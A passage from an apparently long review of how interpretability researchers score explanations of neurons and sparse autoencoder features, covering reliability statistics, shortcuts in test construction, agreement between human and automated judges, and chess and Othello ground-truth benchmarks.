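If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, this chance is about 0.5%. The wrong description would then get a perfect score more than 99% of the time.

The researchers therefore wrote tests from the descriptions. They took 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each one in a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron and checked whether it fitted the description. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday. These tests produced the low precision and recall mentioned earlier.

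The descriptions averaged 0.56 on a measure combining precision and recall, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons, so they did contain real information. But among these 300 neurons, the original score had a correlation of only −0.1 with accuracy on the new tests, so it couldn't be used to pick out the best descriptions. All 300 original scores were high, and the score may still separate good descriptions from bad ones over its full range.

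Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for the same kind of error in SAE features without using descriptions. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asked it to write 10 similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new passages that activated it. In an SAE with about a million features, they examined 1,347 features with automated scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

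Most high-scoring features passed, and about 6% did badly. The share that did badly may be higher across the whole SAE, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and any that stopped responding to shortened versions of the original passages. These exclusions removed about four fifths of their sample and probably left the simpler features. Average sensitivity was also lower in wider SAEs, which have more features.

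To test whether the new passages were just poor imitations, people compared passages with a feature's original examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Tian and colleagues conclude that the features are at fault. Features can fail in this way because training an SAE rewards it for using few features at once, so a feature for mathematics may not activate when a more specific one for algebra does.

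But the check relies on people's sense of which passages are alike. Imagine that a language model reads sentences about harbours and writes ten more, some without the word "port". Most readers couldn't tell the new sentences from the old ones, but unit 212 would be inactive on those without the word. Its measured sensitivity would be low, even though it responds reliably to a property the readers overlooked. Low sensitivity therefore shows that the obvious reading of a feature is wrong or incomplete, but not whether the feature is unreliable or has a different meaning.

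Scores can also be too low. Tian and colleagues examined features with high sensitivity and low automated scores and found that most looked interpretable, so they attribute the low scores mainly to noise in the scoring. Looking interpretable is weak evidence by itself, but these features also activated on new passages similar to those that had activated them before, which a unit without structure would rarely do.

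### Scores and effects on the output

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* transplanted activity between prompts to test whether the described neurons had a causal role. If a neuron carries the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", giving it the activity it had when the prompt said 2000 should make the model answer 2001.

The researchers ran such tests for numbers, verbs, times and places. For each concept, they transplanted the activity of the neurons that GPT-4's descriptions most confidently linked to it. Except for numbers, this changed the answer no more often than transplanting the same number of random neurons. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words had much larger effects. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this criterion accounted for 80% of the total effect, so the descriptions had missed neurons that mattered.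 But the researchers never found a task in which transplanting one neuron changed the answer as predicted, which suggests that single neurons in this model were too small a unit for the test.

For SAE features, the link between scores and effects is also weak. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs and compared their detection scores with how well their features could steer a model, which means amplifying a feature to push the model's output towards a concept. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so if two of these SAEs are picked at random, the one with the higher score is also better for steering about 65% of the time. When the researchers kept only the features that most affected the model's next-token predictions, the correlation disappeared.

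Paulo and colleagues give an example of a feature that detection undervalues. Amplifying it makes the model produce words related to reputation, an effect that is easy to describe. But the passages that activate it have no simple theme, and its detection score was only 0.6.

### Scoring the same features twice

Suppose that two researchers score the same features with slightly different settings. Their results may differ a lot, as van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found with SAEs from a small and a larger language model. They changed one setting at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that wrote the descriptions, or the wording of the descriptions. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation:

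ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features)

It is close to 1 if each feature keeps its score when the setting changes, and close to 0 if a feature's score varies as much across settings as scores vary across features. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. The researchers call anything under 0.5 poor. Each cell below gives the smaller model first.

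| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Changing the collection of texts can legitimately change a feature's score, since a feature for program code may look meaningless in an encyclopaedia. The draw of examples should make no difference, but the ten best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another only about as much as chance would predict. A list of the top ten features from a single draw therefore mostly reflects luck. Fuzzing scores also changed when descriptions were reworded without changing their meaning.

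Averages over many features were much steadier. The average detection score on the smaller model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts. But differences between types of SAE were small too, and a type that did better on one measure often did worse on another. For simulation on the smaller model, which examples were drawn accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%.

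A low ICC can also arise if the features are all about equally interpretable, because then there is little real difference to detect. The experiment was also limited to one scorer, one layer per model and at most 267 features per condition. Still, it shows that one feature's score from a single draw means very little.

### Earning a score without the description

Repeating an evaluation can't reveal a flaw that is present every time. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) looked for such flaws in how software builds the test items. The main data were fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their descriptions. A typical run for one feature has 20 active passages and 5 inactive ones.

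According to Neuronpedia's documentation, inactive passages have random tokens highlighted in the same proportion as active ones, but the software counts the two differently. In an active passage, it marks only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activity. In an inactive passage, it marks as many tokens as had any activity in the average active passage, rounded up. If a feature is typically active on three tokens but reaches the 30% threshold on only one, active passages get one mark and inactive ones get three. For an SAE on a small version of GPT-2, the averages were 1.9 marks per active passage and 3.6 per inactive passage.

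So one can do the test by counting marks. Chen's rule is to answer "no" if a passage has exactly the number of marks that the software gives to inactive passages, and "yes" otherwise. Over 500 features, its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. In one run, every active passage had one mark and every inactive passage had two, so counting got all 25 answers right.

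The rule has an advantage over the language models because it uses the number of marks in the inactive passages, which the software calculates from the feature's activity and doesn't give to the language models. Chen therefore tried a version that needs only the unlabelled passages of a run and answers "yes" if a passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked one. It scored 0.905. Because Chen had devised this version after seeing the data, he fixed it before testing it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On 27 runs from a newer model, Gemma 2, it also scored higher, but the difference was too uncertain to show that it did better.

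Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. The reconstruction is probably right, because rerunning the scoring software reproduced the stored order of the passages in all 2,030 runs he checked.

Other test sets have similar flaws. EleutherAI's current software puts a mark at the same position in every inactive passage, and a rule that uses only this position scores 0.978. Most of Neuronpedia's GPT-2 passages are 17 tokens long and have the highest activity on the middle token. A simulator that predicts activity only on that token has an average correlation of 0.732.

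The test sets from Bills and colleagues reward a different kind of partial knowledge. Chen examined 400 of their neurons and considered a hypothetical predictor given the average activity of each passage but no information about individual tokens. It would score 0.288, while GPT-4 scored 0.160. A description that correctly names the topic of the active passages deserves some credit, but a simulation score doesn't separate that credit from credit for picking out the right tokens.

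### Whether the shortcuts change the results

A shortcut that exists isn't necessarily one that language models take. Chen tested this by giving the inactive passages the same patterns of marks as the active ones. For any rule that reads only the marks,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the marks in active and inactive passages follow the same distribution and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. With matched marks TV is 0, so counting can do no better than guessing, and the counting rule duly fell to 0.499. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models behind the stored scores, scored almost exactly the same as before (a change of −0.001). It evidently hadn't been counting marks. The evidence on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other main scorer, is less reassuring. It was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an active passage when the middle token was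 unmarked, though such passages may simply be harder to judge.

Chen concludes that we can learn little about the descriptions from the level of these scores, but that published rankings have not been shown to be wrong. To test the rankings, he scored 49 features on both Neuronpedia's passages and new passages cut at random positions. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, and the test did not show that the flaw in Neuronpedia's passages had reordered the features. This is weak evidence that the rankings are sound, because the test also detected nothing when Chen deliberately planted a shortcut. That shortcut had hardly changed the ranking, so it is unknown whether the test would detect one that changed it more.

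The scores were higher on Neuronpedia's passages for 44 of the 49 features, averaging 0.478 against 0.331. A follow-up experiment showed that this was because those passages were shorter, and that putting the peak in the middle made almost no difference. If the developers of two SAEs used passages of different lengths, a gap of this size could easily be mistaken for a difference between the SAEs.

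### Two comparisons to print beside a score

Chen proposes that researchers publish two further numbers with each score. One is the best result, S, of any rule that sees how the items were built but reads neither the text nor the description. The other is the scorer's own result with a shuffled description, meaning one that belongs to a different feature. A score counts as evidence about a description only if

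score with the real description > S, and score with a shuffled description ≤ S

The stored fuzzing scores on GPT-2 fail the first condition because 0.838 is less than 0.969. Llama's score with matched marks meets it easily. The model's answers were about as good as before, but the alternative explanation no longer applied.

The second condition, in which the scorer gets the wrong description, covers shortcuts that nobody has thought of. For example, a scorer might use the fact that the marked words in inactive passages look haphazard, which no rule about positions or counts would capture. If it still scores well with the wrong description, its score didn't depend on having the right one. On passages cut at random positions, Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the real description and 0.013 with a shuffled one, while rules based on position scored close to zero. Llama 3.1 8B, a small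 open model, scored 0.194 with the real description and 0.019 with a shuffled one. Language models can therefore use descriptions to predict activity, even when the items contain no obvious shortcut.

Some measures don't respond properly to a wrong description. Oikarinen's *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* found that many common ones give the same score after massive changes to the labels that mark where a concept is present.

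Both comparisons are easy to run, and a score that fails them deserves little trust. But passing them only shows that a description is better than an irrelevant one, such as one about cookery for unit 212. The description "harbours and shipping" would pass unless the test set included USB ports and marinas.

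## Do people and automated judges agree about which features are interpretable?

An automated score can be free of shortcuts and still measure something other than what a person would call interpretable. Researchers encountered this problem with topic models long before they used language models as judges. A topic model groups words that tend to occur together in a collection of documents, and people label each group by reading its most probable words. Researchers used to compare these models by held-out likelihood, or how well a model predicts the words in documents it hasn't seen. Many assumed that better predictions meant more meaningful topics.

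Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested that assumption in *Reading Tea Leaves* with a task called word intrusion. A participant sees six words in random order. Five are among the most probable words in one topic, and the sixth is improbable in that topic but common in another. In "nurse, clinic, violin, surgeon, patient, hospital", nearly everyone would pick "violin". If the five words have nothing in common, people can only guess, with a one in six chance of being right. Models with better held-out likelihood often did worse on this task, so the statistical score and human judgement could rank models in opposite orders.

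Later researchers built coherence scores, which measure how often a topic's top words occur near each other in ordinary text. These matched human ratings much better. But *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) found that a coherence score could rate one model above another when people saw no real difference between them. So an automated judge that agreed with people about one generation of models needs to be checked again on the next.

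Word intrusion is also biased, because it gives higher scores to word groups that match a category people already have. If a topic consisted of one newspaper editor's favourite words, it would reflect a real pattern in the text, but participants would fail to find the intruder.

### A similarity measure in place of image raters

For image networks, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants in the two-choice task with a formula. It uses DreamSim, a network that rates how alike two images look, which its developers fitted to people's judgements of similarity. For a test photograph q, let

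s(q) = (average similarity to strongly activating references) − (average similarity to weakly activating references)

If q⁺ is the test photograph that activates the unit and q⁻ is the one that doesn't, the simulated participant chooses correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−α[s(q⁺) − s(q⁻)]))

where α sets how decisively a difference in similarity settles the choice. The average over many trials is the Machine Interpretability Score. For example, if s(q⁺) is 0.2, s(q⁻) is −0.05 and α is 10, the probability is about 92%. If the two photographs have the same value of s, it is 50%.

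The score correlated well with the accuracy of participants in earlier experiments. The researchers also used it to pick units they predicted would be especially easy or hard, and new participants' results matched the predictions. Since the formula needs no participants, they could apply it to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have lower scores. Colin and colleagues had looked for such a relationship in six networks, too few to establish it.

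The formula predicts how well people do without identifying the feature. It measures only whether one photograph looks more like the references than another does. This supports the suspicion that people often solve the two-choice task by overall resemblance, without working out what the unit responds to. The formula can also use the weakly activating references, as people did when the other references were uninformative.

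The low scores of accurate networks may therefore mean that their units are less orderly, or that the units group images by properties that DreamSim gives little weight because people do. We can't tell which from the agreement between the formula and people, since both would give the second kind of unit a low score.

### Blinded ratings of SAE features

Bricken and colleagues had a rater score neurons and SAE features out of 14 without knowing which was which. The rubric covered the rater's confidence in an explanation, how consistently the examples fitted it, and how specific it was. The median score was 12 for SAE features and 0 for neurons. A language model also predicted the activity of SAE features more accurately than that of neurons, so the human and automated judges both ranked SAE features higher.

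*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) compared gated SAEs with ordinary ones. Raters answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether a feature was interpretable, without knowing which type of SAE it came from. They rated the two types about equally interpretable, though the gated SAEs reconstructed the model's activations with fewer active features.

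Blinding stops raters from favouring their own method, but they still see familiar patterns. A blinded rater who reads three sentences about harbours will still think of harbours. If both methods produce features that look clearer than they are, a blinded comparison can rank the methods correctly while overstating how well anyone understands either.

Language models now often do this rating. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate 100 features from each of several SAEs from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activating examples were. Features from their own SAE averaged 4.44, and those from a standard one averaged 4.15. Amplifying features associated with helpful answers improved a model's responses in 62.5% of cases with their SAE, but in only 26% with the standard one. The standard SAE's features were therefore rated nearly as coherent, but amplifying them usually did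 not have the effect that their associations suggested.

Zeng and colleagues also report that their SAE found 5,319 "interpretable features", compared with 2,916 for the standard one. They counted a feature as interpretable if its activation exceeded a fixed threshold and it was active in at least four contexts, without requiring a person or a model to interpret it.

### Two researchers and forty features

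In *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent describes what activates each SAE feature, what amplifying the feature does to the model's output, and how the two are connected. For instance, one feature responds to text about tourism, and amplifying it makes destination names such as Malibu and Puglia more likely. A language model scores the connection from 1 to 5, and 4 is a pass.

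To validate this score, two researchers experienced with SAEs rated the connections for 40 features. Neither saw the automated scores or the other's ratings. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the automated score. Their pass or fail decisions matched the automated ones on 38 and 37 of the 40 features, and matched each other on 37.

Two language models agreed with each other less than the people agreed with the first model. When Liu and colleagues gave a second model the same evidence, it made the same pass or fail decision about the connection 80.4% of the time, and the rank correlation was 0.65. The samples probably explain part of the gap. The 40 features the researchers judged were chosen to cover low, middling and high scores, which are easy to rank. The second model judged features from a larger pool, four fifths of which had passed all the agent's tests, so it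 often had to rank features of similar quality.

The researchers rated how plausible the connections were, and a fluent reader can connect many things. One feature responds to the word "alone" and promotes words such as "horrible" and "cruel". The agent's explanation is that isolation evokes negative feelings. Another responds to currencies and promotes "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican". Among 215 features with well-supported accounts of both what they respond to and what they promote, Liu and colleagues classified 63.7% as linking two different but related concepts, and only 7% as having no established link. One of the exceptions responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

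A simple control would pair the inputs of one feature with the outputs of another and ask the same judges to find a connection. If they often found one, the 63.7% would partly reflect their ability to invent connections. The two researchers gave the same label to only 70% of features when judging whether the inputs and outputs expressed the same concept, related concepts or unconnected ones, which suggests that this is a real concern.

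### Five medical experts and the best sixty features

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained an SAE on a system that matches medical questions to relevant documents. A language model described each feature, and five medical experts used the descriptions to predict whether a feature would be active on a passage. Across 30 features with one passage each, the experts' averaged answers were right for 27 and had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth.

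The researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest automated scores, out of 2,379, so the experts tested descriptions from the top 2.5%. Across all the features, the average correlation between a language model's predictions and the truth was only 0.44.

Such a selection can make accuracy look much higher than it is across all descriptions. Suppose, hypothetically, that experts answer correctly 95% of the time with one fifth of the descriptions, and 50% of the time with the rest, which are useless. A random sample would give an accuracy of 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59%, while a sample from the top 60 could give 95% with the same SAE and experts.

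Luck can also put features in the top 60. The automated score used at most six texts per feature, three active and three inactive. A judge that ordered six texts at random would rank all three active ones first one time in 20. Even if every description were useless, about 119 of the 2,379 features would get a perfect ordering, twice as many as the researchers needed. The descriptions weren't all useless, because the experts gave 27 correct answers, compared with the 15 or so expected from useless descriptions. Most of the selected descriptions were informative, but we learn little from the experiment about the other 2,319.

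Selection doesn't account for the whole difference between 0.81 and 0.44, because the two figures measure different things. The 0.81 is a single correlation across all 30 features, based on the average of five experts' answers. The 0.44 comes from a small language model and is the average of correlations calculated separately for each feature. The experts' accuracy is also uncertain, because it is based on only 30 answers, which are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 74% to 97%.

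The experiment also can't show whether medical expertise helped. Lay people might have done almost as well, because the descriptions had to use plain language, such as "heart attack" instead of an abbreviation, and many features concerned subjects like kidney stones or bone. Comparing medical experts with lay people would have shown whether a judge's knowledge affects how interpretable a feature seems. This is difficult to study with everyday images because everyone is an expert in them.

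### Why agreement doesn't establish correctness

Agreement between two judges is a reason to trust their answer more only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that half of 100 descriptions are correct and that a judge accepts all the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The judge accepts 80 descriptions, and 62.5% of those are correct. If a second judge is equally good but makes mistakes independently, both will accept the 50 correct descriptions and about 18 wrong ones (0.6 × 0.6 × 50), which raises the correct share to 74%. If the second judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the two always agree, and the share stays at 62.5%.

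People and automated judges probably share mistakes. Language models learn from human writing which things belong together, and DreamSim learned from human ratings which images look alike. If a person and a language model saw the top examples for unit 212, both would probably answer "harbours and shipping". They would agree completely, but both would be wrong, because the unit responds to "port".

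The medical study is a small test of how agreement relates to accuracy. Bouchacourt and Brison had three language models predict activity from written descriptions, lists of characteristic words, or raw examples. The main model's accuracy, measured by correlation and averaged over six datasets, was 0.31 using descriptions, 0.30 using word lists and 0.20 using raw examples.

| What the model received | Average accuracy (correlation with the truth) | Agreement between models (range of correlations) |
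|---|---|---|
| Written description | 0.31 | 0.49–0.83 |
| List of words | 0.30 | 0.42–0.71 |
| Raw examples | 0.20 | 0.17–0.56 |

Agreement carries some information, since the models agreed least when they had the least useful evidence. But they agreed more when given written descriptions than when given word lists, and were hardly more accurate. This may be because every reader of a description looks for the same thing, whether or not it is the right thing.

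The argument about shared priors doesn't imply that people and models are usually wrong. Their shared knowledge also lets them recognise a feature that really does represent harbours. The argument applies more to judges who read examples than to experiments whose outcome could surprise both people and models. If a description predicts that a feature will be active on "marina" and the feature isn't, the description fails, however natural it seemed.

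### What a machine judge can do that people can't

A machine judge can examine far more evidence than a person. One feature studied by Liu and colleagues had 45 examples on a public website, most of them dominated by the English word "the". Anyone reading these examples would probably have called it a feature for "the". The agent ran the model on each of the about 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and found strong activity on "InThe" and on Italian words such as "nella", which means "in the". A description based on the Italian forms then passed every test of where the feature should and shouldn't be active.

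Another feature did not activate on any token alone. When the agent put "Despite" before each token, 39 tokens activated it, including "soundness" and "flawless". No reader of examples could have tested the whole vocabulary in both contexts. Such a search can correct a prior shared by people and models because it finds activity that neither expected. But the agent still has to choose the contexts, and a person or model still has to describe the result.

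Controls are also easier to run with automated judges. Researchers can give the judges descriptions that belong to other features, or examples from random networks, and repeat the test thousands of times. People get tired and may guess that some items are controls. These advantages justify using automated judges for most of the work, but neither control can reveal a concept that the judge lacks.

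### The dispute over neurons

The largest disagreement between judges concerns neurons in language models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL that year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, according to Cammarata, who started the project. In 2026 he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles in a modern model have one main function and another 7% have two related ones.

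| | Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One-layer language model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What was judged | Neurons, across their range of activity | Whole neurons | Positive and negative activity separately |
| Judge | One blinded rater with a rubric | GPT-4's predictions of activity | Preliminary audits |
| Result | Median of 0 out of 14 | About 1.7% interpretable | About 90% with one main job |

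These figures can't measure progress in understanding neurons, because the models, the units and the standards all changed. Changing the threshold alone can greatly change the result. In the OpenAI study, just over 0.3% of neurons scored at least 0.8, about a fifth of the share given by the most generous measure.

Some of the improvement seems to come from the networks themselves. When researchers first studied the image classifier InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), its last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after architectural improvements that kept the network's size and training data the same. He also retrained the original architecture, and its deep layers were still messy. If looser naming explained all of the improvement, the original architecture should have become readable too. This is good evidence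 that the networks really differ, though a blinded rater would make it stronger.

Better tools also contributed. With a tool that used only preceding text, a neuron about the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs, but Cammarata found that it was often detecting that "boat" would come next. Arora and colleagues studied circuits, which are sets of units that together produce a behaviour. Measuring neurons before the layer mixes their activity into its output, instead of after, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for choosing neurons, about 200 were enough to reproduce a model's handling of subject–verb agreement almost perfectly. This result doesn't depend on people being able to name the neurons, and it doesn't show that they can.

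Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what activates it. A neuron's contribution is its activity multiplied by a fixed list of numbers, so it always points in the same direction or the exact opposite. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the 2023 finding that neurons activate on unrelated texts, as the "John" neuron illustrates.

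### Looser naming

Other changes make it easier to call a neuron interpretable. Counting positive and negative activity separately lets a neuron with one meaning for each sign pass twice, whereas someone rating the whole neuron might have failed it. This is reasonable for modern models, whose neurons can be strongly active in both directions. It would have made no difference in the one-layer model from 2023, because its neurons couldn't have negative activity.

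Ignoring weak activity matters more. At low activity, the Titanic neuron also responds to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says that the number of related things tends to grow at weaker activity, and that his samples look cleanest at strong activity. Bricken and colleagues' rater saw examples from the whole range of activity, which is a harder test.

The easier test is defensible if weak activity hardly matters to the model. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each token in one model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in 23 open models and found that other models needed many more of their neurons. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share needed ranged from 21.5% in the largest model to 37.9% in the smallest, compared with 7.8% in the original experiment. Descriptions of only the strongest activity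 would therefore leave out more of what those models use.

Judges have the most room to be generous when they decide whether concepts are "related". Cammarata argues that most neurons that seem to mix concepts have expanded in small steps to cover nearby ones, as the "iy" neuron did when it came to include "do it yourself". But small steps can connect almost any two concepts, and a judge who sees only the first and last can usually invent the steps between. Checkpoints saved during training provide better evidence. If they show that the neuron responded first to "iy", then to "diy" and only later to the full phrase, that order supports the explanation.

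The best-known example is an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now believes that it responds to a V shape common to both. This claim is better than "cats and cars" because it can be tested on images with neither. If it is right, a plain V on a blank background should activate the neuron, and a cat's face with the V covered should activate it much less. Without such tests, "V shape" could be another case of a judge finding something that two groups of pictures share, since almost any two groups share something.

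### Tests of the new descriptions

Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions in ways that require more than naming a feature. Besides the prediction and simulation tests described earlier, they gave a model a neuron's description and had it write text to activate that neuron. The text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that only sounded plausible would seldom produce this result, so the descriptions must contain information about what activates the neurons.

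The test is weaker at checking whether a description has the right scope. Given the description "harbours and shipping", a model could write about a busy port, and that text would strongly activate unit 212 even if the description had the wrong scope. The simulation test is more demanding because it penalises errors on individual tokens, but its result of 73% applies to strong activity.

Another question is whether neurons do better than arbitrary directions in the same layer. Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines in their study of what neurons do within circuits. This comparison matters just as much for descriptions of neurons, because annotators of BERT found patterns as easily in random directions as in neurons. If descriptions of random directions predicted activity equally well, the high scores would reflect the structure of the text and of the layer as a whole, and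 would give no reason to prefer neurons.

The choice of text could also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents the Goodfire researchers used and proposes testing on gibberish, on new patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to defeat its safety training. In ordinary text, a judge can often guess what a model will do by reading the prompt, so testingthewaters suggests checking whether an explanation is more informative than the prompt alone. This would be a useful baseline for any judge because it separates what the judge knows about the neuron from what the judge knows about language.

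Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their top examples, descriptions and effects, then used them to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The names were therefore accurate enough to be useful, though the selected neurons seem to have missed some of the relevant information.

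### What the critics dispute

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* also reports three objections to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University regarded it as a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but said it did little to change the overall picture.

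Potts's objection was weaker after the technical studies of November, which tested parts of the argument, than it had been in October. Hilton's could still be right even if the 90% figure is correct, because someone could name nearly every neuron in a model and still be unable to explain how thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata himself accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question, and says some people have taken his claims too far.

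The evidence supports better networks and better tools as causes of the change since 2023, but how much of the rise to 90% they explain is still unknown. A blinded experiment could separate their effects from that of looser naming. Researchers would mix neurons from the 2023 models, neurons from recent models and random directions from both, then have the same judges rate all of them with the old rubric and with the new tools. A much larger rise in ratings for neurons than for random directions would mean that the new tools reveal something about neurons, while an equal rise would mean that the judges had become easier to satisfy.

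## Do the methods still work where people lack intuitions but the answers are known?

Judges can become too generous because nobody has an independent list of what the units in a language model represent. In some other domains, the answers are known. A short program can work out which piece stands on every square of a chessboard, and biological databases record the roles of many stretches of protein. Researchers can score a unit against these answers without asking whether anyone recognises a pattern. If interpretability methods worked mainly because their users are good at recognising faces and words, they should do badly in these domains.

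### Dogs, leaves and foxes

Saliency maps allow a fairly direct comparison, because the same method can be applied to familiar and unfamiliar images. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,150 online participants to predict the answers of image classifiers. They scored each prediction against the classifier's actual answer, so finding a map convincing did not in itself raise a participant's score.

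In each of three rounds, participants studied five images labelled with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Most also saw a saliency map with each image they studied, but nobody saw maps while predicting. A control group saw maps that highlighted visually striking regions and were unrelated to the classifier.

The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Another distinguished the leaves of two plant families, which the researchers chose because a leaf's outline doesn't reveal its family. The last labeled foxes as kit foxes or red foxes and often confused the two. In the husky and wolf task and the fox task, half of the classifiers' answers were wrong, so a participant who simply named the animal would score 50%.

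The table gives accuracy with maps divided by accuracy without them, combined over the three rounds. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (ignores the classifier) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
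| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion (covers parts of the image) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

GradCAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with huskies and wolves. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with leaves. Nothing helped with foxes.

These results count against a simple version of the inflation claim, in which maps work for familiar things and fail for unfamiliar ones. The maps helped lay people with leaves, which they can't classify by family, but not with foxes. The benefit was larger for dogs than for leaves, though. By the last round, GradCAM had raised accuracy on dogs from 62.9% to 84.1%, which is 57% of the possible improvement. The best map for leaves raised it from 78.6% to 86.3%, or 36% of the possible improvement.

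Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where the classifier looked but not what it saw there. A viewer needs no further explanation when a map highlights the snow around a husky, but when it highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour mattered. The researchers found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This explanation is plausible, but the study used only three sets of images, and many other differences between the sets could produce the same trend.

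If the explanation is right, a saliency map shows viewers where to look but leaves them to supply the concept. It works when the right concept is obvious once they look there, which can happen with leaf veins as well as with snow. The experiment measured how much the maps helped, not how helpful people thought the maps were. So it shows that the methods can be useful outside familiar domains, but not whether familiarity makes them look better than they are.

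### Scoring features against the board

Board games make it possible to test interpretability methods without a human judge. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on two small language models, one for chess and one for Othello. In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs, and a player flips any line of opposing discs enclosed between two of their own. The models had learned only from lists of moves, with no picture of the board. Still, the chess model proposed a legal move 99.8% of the time, which would be hard without keeping track of the pieces.

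The researchers wrote down properties of the board that are either true or false, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, which gives 768 properties. Othello has 128. To compare a feature with a property, they used the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's active positions that have the property, and recall is the share of positions with the property that activate the feature. An SAE's coverage is the F1 score of its best feature for each property, averaged over all the properties.

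Their other measure is board reconstruction. They used 1,000 games to find every feature with a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. On 1,000 different games, they predicted that a property was true whenever any of the features found for it was active, then compared the predicted boards with the real ones.

An SAE can do well on one measure and only moderately on the other. Suppose three features each respond to a different common arrangement of pieces that includes a white knight on f3, and each is active in a different third of the positions with that knight. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. Coverage for this property is therefore 0.5, even though the three features together identify the knight every time.

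| What the researchers tested | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
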